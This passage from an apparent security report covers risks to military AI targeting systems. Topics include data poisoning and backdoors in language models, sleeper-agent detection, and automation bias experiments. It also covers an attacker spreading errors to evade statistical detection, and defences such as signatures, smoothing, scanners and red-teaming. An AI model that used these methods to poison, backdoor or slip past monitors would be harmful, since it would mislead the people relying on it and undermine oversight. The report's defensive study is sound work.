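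Banerjee and Aarne cite Pliny the Liberator's reported poisoning of DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that attacks on AI integrity are "already happening in the wild". They infer that a coordinated campaign by a state could do far more, since Pliny acted alone. A state would have more resources but also a harder task. Pliny wanted a model to ignore its safety rules, and anyone could test whether the poisoning had worked by talking to the model. An enemy that wanted a classified system to overlook a depot could not run such a test.

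None of these incidents is a confirmed compromise of a fielded military AI-DSS. The nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, is the sabotage software described in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026). Its core components date from 2005, and it targeted programs for high-precision calculation and altered their results. It also spread between a facility's computers so that repeating a calculation on another machine would give the same wrong answer. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges that it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that its target was Iran. The likely aim was to slow Iran's nuclear programme, according to Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*.

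The case shows that a state was willing to build a tool for misleading experts when it could have broken their computers instead. It also shows that such a tool can go publicly undocumented for about 20 years, as fast16 did.

### What public silence can show

An attack on an AI-DSS would be unlikely to become public. The attacker would want to keep using the method, and the victim would not want to tell the attacker that it worked or reveal the weakness to other enemies. The evidence would sit on classified networks, and in many cases the victim would not know it had been attacked.

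The lack of public reports of a successful attack proves little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a successful attack has happened, and a 10 per cent chance that such an attack would become public within a few years. If nothing becomes public in that time, the probability that an attack has happened falls only to 47 per cent. If the chance of disclosure were 80 per cent, as it might be for a crude attack that thousands of soldiers could see, the probability would fall to 17 per cent. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence against frequent, obvious attacks but almost none against rare, careful ones, and it is not evidence that careful attacks are happening.

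### Easier ways to mislead an AI-DSS

Many specialists doubt that enemies will bother with sophisticated attacks on models. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), examined attacks that hide objects from military AI. It found many of them infeasible because the attacker would need to know too much about the system and would have no practical way to deliver the attack. Older techniques were often cheaper and more effective. The study concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

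Adversaries have long deceived military computers. During the Vietnam War, US forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to find North Vietnamese supply routes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the expensive project was mildly successful at best, and the enemy on the ground easily fooled it.

Attackers can also use ordinary hacking instead of attacking the model itself. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, if the attacker can get into the network. For example, an intruder who can edit a target's coordinates in a database does not need to design a backdoor in the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) treats strong cyber defence as the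 first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks on US Air Force AI.

These arguments are convincing about printed patches and elaborate backdoors, but less so about language models. The RAND study dates from 2022 and covers only attempts to hide objects, whereas a false report written for a retrieval system requires no mathematics or break-in. Such a report is closer to the old techniques that the RAND team considered practical. Hacking and decoys can also produce misleading recommendations. That they are easy to carry out is a reason to protect databases and check sensor reports first, not to assume that an AI-DSS is safe.

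When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they considered it unlikely that states would invest heavily in degrading AI models, partly because AI was not yet central to developing weapons. They expected that to change as AI became part of weapons and their development. The Iran war has since made AI much more important to targeting, which gives states a stronger reason to interfere with it.

Bad data can also cause harm without an attacker. Officials blame the Minab school strike partly on outdated intelligence, and no enemy is known to have played a part in that error. If a system made 50 harmful errors by accident for every one an enemy caused, an investigator who blamed every error on ordinary causes would be right 98 per cent of the time but would miss every attack.

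## Would the people using the system notice a misleading recommendation?

Armed forces often cite the human decision-maker as the safeguard against a faulty AI-DSS. This works only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation and is willing to act on the doubt. The experiments and past accidents suggest that people sometimes do both, but less reliably when they are rushed or cannot check the recommendation themselves.

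### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, such as striking a decoy because the software labelled it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a real launcher because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable than the person using it.

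Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Respondents judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which these features were partly or fully hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

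Respondents with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice in 20 per cent of rounds. The rate was 25 per cent among those with a little more background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These rates understate how readily people deferred to the AI, because the advice was random and agreed with the respondent about half the time, which left no reason to switch. When the advice disagreed, respondents switched in roughly a third to a half of cases.

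However, switching was not necessarily a mistake. On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to accept help with it. The experiment therefore mainly shows how people treat advice they cannot check, and an officer cannot check a ranking built from more than a hundred data sources either.

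Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to verify the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that, partly because the comparison group took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

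The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The 516 cadet rounds in the analysis make up almost all of the easier rounds with AI advice, so they must include many in which the cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The AI was right in about 258 of these rounds. If cadets first got 77 per cent right, as they did in practice, they needed correcting in about 59 of the 258, and they accepted the correction in 29. On this rough estimate, the scepticism that protected cadets from bad advice also led them to refuse good advice about half the time when they needed it.

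Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but an attacker who corrupts the system after testing benefits from that trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore be least likely to notice a planted error in a system that is usually right.

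The experiment did not test errors of omission, so it does not show whether cadets would notice a launcher missing from a list. It also used students who earned a few bonus points and had not spent long working with a reliable tool. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people in high-stakes settings accept 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong, a much higher figure than the experiment found. Part of the gap may arise because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst using the Maven Smart System may see the software's yellow box before forming an opinion.

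### The Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friend from foe. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organisation that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The crews were formally in charge, but they had little time to question a warning that a missile was heading towards them.

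In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and shot the aircraft down, killing all 290 people aboard. Telling crews to trust their equipment less might have helped in 2003 but would have made things worse in 1988. Neither case involved tampering, but an enemy who understood a crew's habits could exploit them by feeding false alarms to a trusting crew or by teaching a sceptical crew to ignore real alarms.

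### How much time reviewers have

The 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war amount to about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. Over the 38-day campaign, the average was about 14 an hour. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a book on Project Maven that gives a peak of 5,000 targets in one day, or one every 17 seconds.

These rates are for a whole force, in which many people can review targets at once. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours in a day, they would have about 14 minutes per target to review 1,000 targets, enough to compare two satellite images, but less than 3 minutes per target to review 5,000. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list compiled over decades, and that reviewers check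 each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The original analysis can therefore be done well in advance, but reviewers still have to complete the final checks as fast as the strikes are carried out.

Published review times are scarce and sometimes wrong. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on each target that Lavender produced. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, consider this probably incorrect and emphasize the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. A low confidence threshold would let more errors through, however long each review lasted.

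In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the Carnegie scholar and former US official Steven Feldstein calls the time available for review in the Iran war "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should therefore redesign it. Summers describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. An adviser could answer either question carefully without discovering that someone had falsified the data.

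### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. Nobody has reported tampering with any system, but the case is relevant because the strike went ahead even though evidence of the error already existed in several places.

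The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, lists the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

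The targeting staff also had alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform telling them to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. That goes beyond automation bias, because the commanders were overriding the software's warning.

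Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to US officials cited in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff over-relied on the software, counting on a check that its supplier had never agreed to provide. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's review also blamed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

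Accounts of AI's role conflict. Albergotti's sources blame the human analysts who built the target list, and argue that using AI to compare old and new images might have prevented the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both could be true, since software can recommend a site that people entered in a database years earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part Claude played.

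The official findings might settle this, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Investigators submitted a report in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes the head of Central Command as saying in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Cohen reports that Central Command then held on to the report, and that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review. Until the findings are released, the public account depends largely on unnamed officials.

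US staff knew within days that they had hit the wrong place, largely because the consequences were visible. Destroying an empty warehouse doesn't cause the same outcry, and if an attacker removes a launcher from the target list, there may be nothing to investigate.

### What accuracy figures would reveal

Even if reviewers miss individual errors, an attack might still be detectable statistically. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations a day and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. On an average day, 50 are wrong. The standard deviation, which measures the typical variation from day to day, is √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9 recommendations.

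An attacker now changes ten recommendations a day from correct to wrong. Average accuracy falls to 94 per cent, a drop of about 1.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a day at least that bad about 9 per cent of the time, or two or three times a month, so one day's accuracy would not reveal the attack.

Ten days of recommendations would be enough to reveal the extra errors. Out of 10,000 recommendations, staff would expect 500 errors, with a standard deviation of about 22, but would find about 600. Chance would produce an excess that large, 4.6 standard deviations, less than once in 100,000 such periods.

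But this calculation requires someone to check whether each of the 10,000 recommendations was right. Suppose staff can verify only 50 a day, chosen at random. In ten days they would expect 25 errors and find about 30, a difference well within normal variation. They would need about 86 days for the average excess to reach three standard deviations, more than twice the length of the Iran campaign. Even then they would have to rule out innocent causes, since a change in the weather could easily lower accuracy by one percentage point.

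Staff are much more likely to detect the attack if they know where to look. Suppose all ten false recommendations concern one enemy brigade, which is the subject of 40 of the day's 1,000 recommendations. Staff would expect two errors about that brigade but would find 12, which would happen by chance less than once in a million days. Breaking errors down by unit or district could therefore expose in one day an attack that the overall average hides. An attacker could respond by spreading the errors out, but would then lose much of the benefit of choosing which recommendations to falsify.

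Real systems may be far less accurate than the one in this example. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. It has probably improved since. At 60 per cent accuracy, ten extra errors a day would raise the daily count by only about 0.6 standard deviations, so they would be harder to detect statistically. However, users who saw the system make so many mistakes would have more reason to check everything.

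Checking afterwards is the only way to get these figures. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides.

### When users do catch errors

People do catch errors. Soldiers on exercise noticed when the weather degraded an algorithm, ship trackers exposed the phantom tanker, and the analyst who looked at Minab in 2019 saw what had changed. The cadets' low error rate also suggests this. These successes are a good argument for keeping people in the process, but they depended on circumstances that a targeting staff may not have.

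All these people had evidence independent of the faulty output. The cadets had the picture of the aircraft, and the ship trackers had satellite images. A reviewer who checks a recommendation only against the database that produced it will confirm whatever the attacker put there. The independent evidence must also be recent. Albergotti notes that reviewers who did not compare current images of Minab with older ones had little reason to doubt that it was a military site.

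A reviewer also needs the authority to delay a strike. The Minab alerts achieved nothing because commanders could set them aside. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes stricter practices that US forces had adopted in earlier years, including using several intelligence sources, consulting teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. These practices take time, so a commander under pressure to produce targets has an incentive to skip them.

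Users also need to know how the system fails. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change constantly, and that the Pentagon wants new ones in service within 30 days of release. An analyst who has spent months learning one model's weaknesses may find that the next has different ones. Explanations from the software do not reliably solve this, since research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests they can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Designs that make users verify the output themselves work better.

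Even good reviewers may notice an error without realising that an attacker caused it. On the attacked day in the example, 940 recommendations are right and 60 are wrong, ten of them because of the attacker. Suppose reviewers question 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of the right ones. They raise 148 objections, of which 94 are false alarms, 45 concern ordinary errors and nine concern errors the attacker caused. If the staff correct each mistake without looking into its cause, they will stop nine of the attacker's ten recommendations that day, but the attacker can try again the next day.

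## How can these systems be hardened and tested?

Engineers can defend an AI-DSS at every stage, from collecting training data to recovering after an attack. Most published defences stop the attacks their designers anticipated, but many fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

### Provenance, signatures and filters

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. For a satellite image, the record might list the satellite, the time, the ground station and everyone who later labeled it. Digital signatures make this record hard to falsify. Software at the ground station uses a secret key to sign the image file's hash, which is a kind of checksum. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches.

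Signatures prevent an intruder from secretly altering images or labels after someone has signed them. They don't catch data that were false from the start, such as an image of a tank that a bribed labeller has marked as a truck. But if investigators find one false label, they can use the signed record to identify everything else that person labelled. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such auditable records, along with filters that look for poisoned content, but consider both seriously underdeveloped.

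Most web text has no signature. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it uses. Developers rely on filters instead, but these have limits. Suppose a filter removes 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly removes 1 per cent of good ones. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data would have to plant 2,500, which automated posting makes easy. In a collection of 100 million documents, the filter would discard about a million good documents along with 2,250 poisoned ones, so nobody could find the attack by reading the discards. A 90 per cent catch rate may also be optimistic, given how the *Phantom Transfer* poison evaded its filter.

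### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion attacks by attacking it while it learns. At each step, the training software alters an image to raise the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered image correctly.

The four-pixel tank model described earlier shows why adversarial training helps. Its weights were 2, −3, 1 and 2, so changing every pixel by 0.1 could move the score by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.8, enough to push it from 0.4 to −0.4. Adversarial training makes a model less likely to rely on large weights that an attacker can exploit. If the retrained model gave the same tank a score of 0.4 with weights whose sizes added up to 3, the same attack could lower the score only to 0.1, and the model would still classify the image as a tank.

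Nobody can tell whether adversarial training has made a model robust, because a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes adversarial training as the most successful defence without a proof of robustness, but notes that stronger attacks later broke many unproven defences.

### Randomised smoothing

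Randomised smoothing does come with a proof. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image smaller than a certain radius can alter this answer. The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the model gives the winning label to a noisy copy. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

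The size of an attack, d, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The attack moves every noisy copy by that distance. In the worst case, the winning label's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). An attack of size 1.0 could cut the share from 99 per cent to Φ(2.33 − 2), or 63 per cent, which is still a majority. At size 1.16, the share could fall to half, so the guarantee no longer holds.

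A visible patch is far outside this radius. Suppose a patch covers 20 by 20 pixels of a grey image and changes each pixel by half the brightness range. The size of the attack is √(400 × 0.5²) = 10, more than eight times the radius. To stay within 1.16, the patch could change each pixel by only 0.058, which would look like a faint tint. Changes of 0.5 would fit within the radius only if the patch covered no more than five pixels. The guarantee also does not cover a wooden decoy, which changes the scene without altering the image.

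Smoothing reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. The larger radii required more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 per cent. The software also has to estimate p by running the model repeatedly. To be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99, it would need about 690 noisy copies that all received the same label. For video at 30 frames a second, that means running the model over 20,000 times a second. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training and raised certified accuracy at every radius, but the guarantee still covers only small changes.

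### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A force that buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data. TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore concentrated on examining models after training. Its final report (Reese et al.) describes two main ways to find a backdoor.

Two methods can help detect a backdoor in a trained model. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to find the pattern that triggers the backdoor. For a vehicle classifier, the software could start with a blank pattern and adjust it until adding it to pictures of tanks made the model answer "truck". If a small white square is enough, the model is suspect. Weight analysis checks the model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. Reese and colleagues found weight analysis fast and effective on small models, especially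 with clean models for comparison, but much weaker on large ones. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power but arguably did best in TrojAI's competitions.

Both are hard to apply to language models. A three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possibilities, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, with no fixed wording to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

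Newer scanners are better at detecting backdoored models, at least when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which varies from case to case, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

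A clean scan is still useful evidence. If a buyer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner misses 12 per cent of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent. But this assumes that the attacker used a kind of backdoor the scanner can find, which a capable attacker would try to avoid.

Weight analysis has also improved. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by the traces it left in a fine-tuned model's parameters. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. However, the two base models were tiny, and the method was weaker on models trained to evade it. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere among the parameters, but not overall.

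Some methods find only text related to a backdoor's trigger, not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search.

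False alarms may be more common in practice than in these tests. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that the clean models used to test detectors do ordinary tasks, and that apparently none has a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A military model might well have one, such as an instruction to use a special report format whenever a certain code word appears. TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody plants. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An attacker could exploit this shortcut like a deliberate trigger, so a scanner that flags it has found a real weakness, but not evidence of sabotage.

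Defenders can also look for backdoors while a model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier read the internal activity of sleeper-agent models, like those of Hubinger and colleagues, and recognised when they were about to misbehave. It rated a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case over 99 per cent of the time, and it did not require information about the trigger. The researchers had built these models themselves, so the result does not show how the classifier would perform on a backdoor designed to avoid it.

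### A military test of detection and removal

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tried both steps on a model that detects intruders on a computer network. The team, led from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, trained the model on about 1.9 million records of network traffic. To plant the backdoor, they changed one field, a packet's "time to live", to 66 in 1 per cent of the records, instead of the usual 62 to 64, and relabelled the malicious records among them as harmless. The model detected 91 per cent of malicious traffic normally but only 5 per cent when the field was 66.

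To find the backdoor, the team calculated how much each of the 121 input fields contributed to each "harmless" verdict, and grouped verdicts with similar patterns. One group contained 3,233 records, all with a time-to-live value of 66. An analyst would find this suspicious because time to live is normally a poor indicator of whether traffic is hostile. The team then cut the connections that carried this field's influence in the suspicious group, without retraining the model. With the trigger present, the model again recognised 91 per cent of malicious traffic, and its accuracy on clean data barely changed. A second backdoor, which used two fields, had reduced recognition to zero, and the same repair restored it to 90 per cent.

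The test was easy in that the network had only about 10,500 parameters, the data came from simulated attacks, and the team had planted the backdoors themselves. The method also needs data in which the trigger appears. A force that trained its own vehicle detector would have the poisoned images, but one that downloaded a language model would not have the poisoned text. Høyheim and colleagues note that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from an accidental quirk in the data, so someone who knows the field has to decide which it is.

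According to TrojAI, completely removing a backdoor from a larger model is an unsolved problem. Repairs can weaken a backdoor, but the defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. Replacing a suspect model is therefore safer than repairing it, if the force has a trustworthy alternative.

### Signed model files

Once a model has passed its tests, the developer can sign its files in the same way as data. Each command post checks the signature before loading the model and refuses any file that does not match. This stops an intruder from swapping in a poisoned version during delivery or on a local server. It also ensures that the model in use is the one the testers examined, so their results apply to it.

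A signature, like a checksum, cannot show that the original model was clean, and an insider who can use the signing key can approve a poisoned one. The key therefore needs tighter protection than the files. Requiring two people from different offices to approve each release would make it harder for an insider to approve a poisoned model. The model's settings need signatures too, because an intruder who changes its standing instructions or the threshold for marking a target can alter the output without touching the model file.

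### Red-teaming, GARD and SABER

In red-teaming, a friendly team attacks a system as an adversary would. The team can find combinations of weaknesses that a scanner would miss, such as a stolen password that lets someone insert false images. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the people and systems around them.

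The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has run two programmes in this area. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) set out to develop defences against broad categories of attack, because existing ones worked only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four public products:

- Armory, a virtual testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models
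- APRICOT, a set of photographs of real printed patches
- a Google collection of sample defences on which researchers can practise

According to DARPA (2021), the toolbox covers evasion, poisoning, and attempts to copy a model or extract private data from it. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA handed GARD's defensive capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. These four products make it easier to compare defences and expose weak ones, but none is the general defence that GARD was meant to produce.

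The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team to attack military AI in realistic conditions. Researchers have mostly tested attacks in controlled settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* page. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme in four stages. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the team plans for four months, then spends nine months on a stage with four exercises on uncrewed ground vehicles. It then repeats the exercises with drones and finally writes up its methods. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and that an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data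 pipeline and the links between them.

The exercises will give the red team different amounts of information, from full knowledge of a system to almost none. Comparing the results should show how much keeping a system's details secret protects it. The team will also test poisoned training data and measure how well its attacks avoid detection, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

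SABER leaves out much of what an AI-DSS contains. It excludes language models, and its test systems are autonomous vehicles and drones, although the scoring includes the effect on a human supervisor's decisions. The programme assesses vulnerabilities and does not develop defences, though the red team will share its findings. The results should apply fairly well to the software that labels vehicles in Maven's images, but hardly at all to the models that summarise reports. They may also take a while, since Kitware (2026), a contractor developing physical attacks for SABER, announced its two-year, $4 million contract only in May 2026.

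A red team that fails to break a system provides limited reassurance. If 50 randomly chosen attacks all failed, testers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of such attacks would succeed. But an enemy does not choose attacks at random and needs only one to work.

### CSET's advice to commanders

Commanders can reduce the risk by deciding when to use a system and for what purpose. *Beyond Targeting*, published by Georgetown's CSET, advises them to consider a system's scope, the data behind it and the role of human judgement.

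A system's scope is the set of tasks and conditions it has been tested for. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in pictures of Houston but may fail in Germany, where the landscape is different. They would trust a prediction of where a missile will land much more than a prediction of an uprising, because a missile's path follows physical laws. They also worry about chatbots sold as all-purpose assistants, because users will give them tasks that nobody has tested them on.

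CSET wants commanders to ask whether the training data actually support the system's conclusions. Data about real combat are scarce, and enemy deception can skew them. Judgement remains necessary because no amount of data can settle a question such as what the enemy will do next. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin thousands of times, which can establish that heads comes up half the time but not how the next toss will land.

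CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and under what conditions staff may use the system. Operators should train on its limitations, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam. Units should renew their certification regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI safety, and record both software flaws and user mistakes.

CSET focuses mainly on accidents and misuse, and it does not measure how much these steps help. A narrow scope is probably the most valuable step for security, because testers have fewer cases to cover and attackers have fewer openings. Regular certification will be hard to combine with the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

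### Checking inputs

Once a system is in service, software can inspect each input before the model uses it. The largest comparison of such checks for printed patches is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 defences against 94 kinds of patch designed to hide people from object detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false detections, was 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77. Another, PAD, reached 76 but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

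Attackers who knew the defence did much better. They easily got past one defence, SAC, although PAD held up well. In a test with printed patches and a phone camera, however, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. An AI-DSS that did this to vehicles would hide the targets it was supposed to find. Retraining on a wider range of patches helped some defences cope with unfamiliar ones. Against one pattern missing from its training data, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71, but another defence improved only from 18 to 22.

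Two of the 11 defences came with a mathematical guarantee against patches of a limited size and number. On one detector, they scored about 69 against a single patch, compared with 87 for NutNet, so the guarantee came with considerably lower accuracy. Most work on certified patch detection uses a single square patch, according to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), but an enemy can paint stripes instead.

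Another kind of check refuses suspicious inputs instead of repairing them. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes one that provably refuses every attacked image if the attacker's change is within a set size, but it also refuses some clean images. Like smoothing, it covers small changes spread over the image. In a command post, a refused image should go to a person, because discarding it would let an enemy hide a site by making pictures of it look suspicious.

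Input checks are much less effective against backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) points out that a filter cannot remove a trigger the defender does not know about, especially if the trigger is an ordinary part of the system's context. It also cites an attack that rerankers and two filtering tools failed to stop, in which keywords made agents leak information through disguised search requests.

### Limiting what retrieved text can do

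Filters cannot recognise every false or hostile text, so designers can limit what any outside text can change. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because a language model might ignore them. For example, an agent that has read an unverified document could lose permission to edit target lists or send orders until a person approves its next step. Even a successful prompt injection could then change only what the agent writes.

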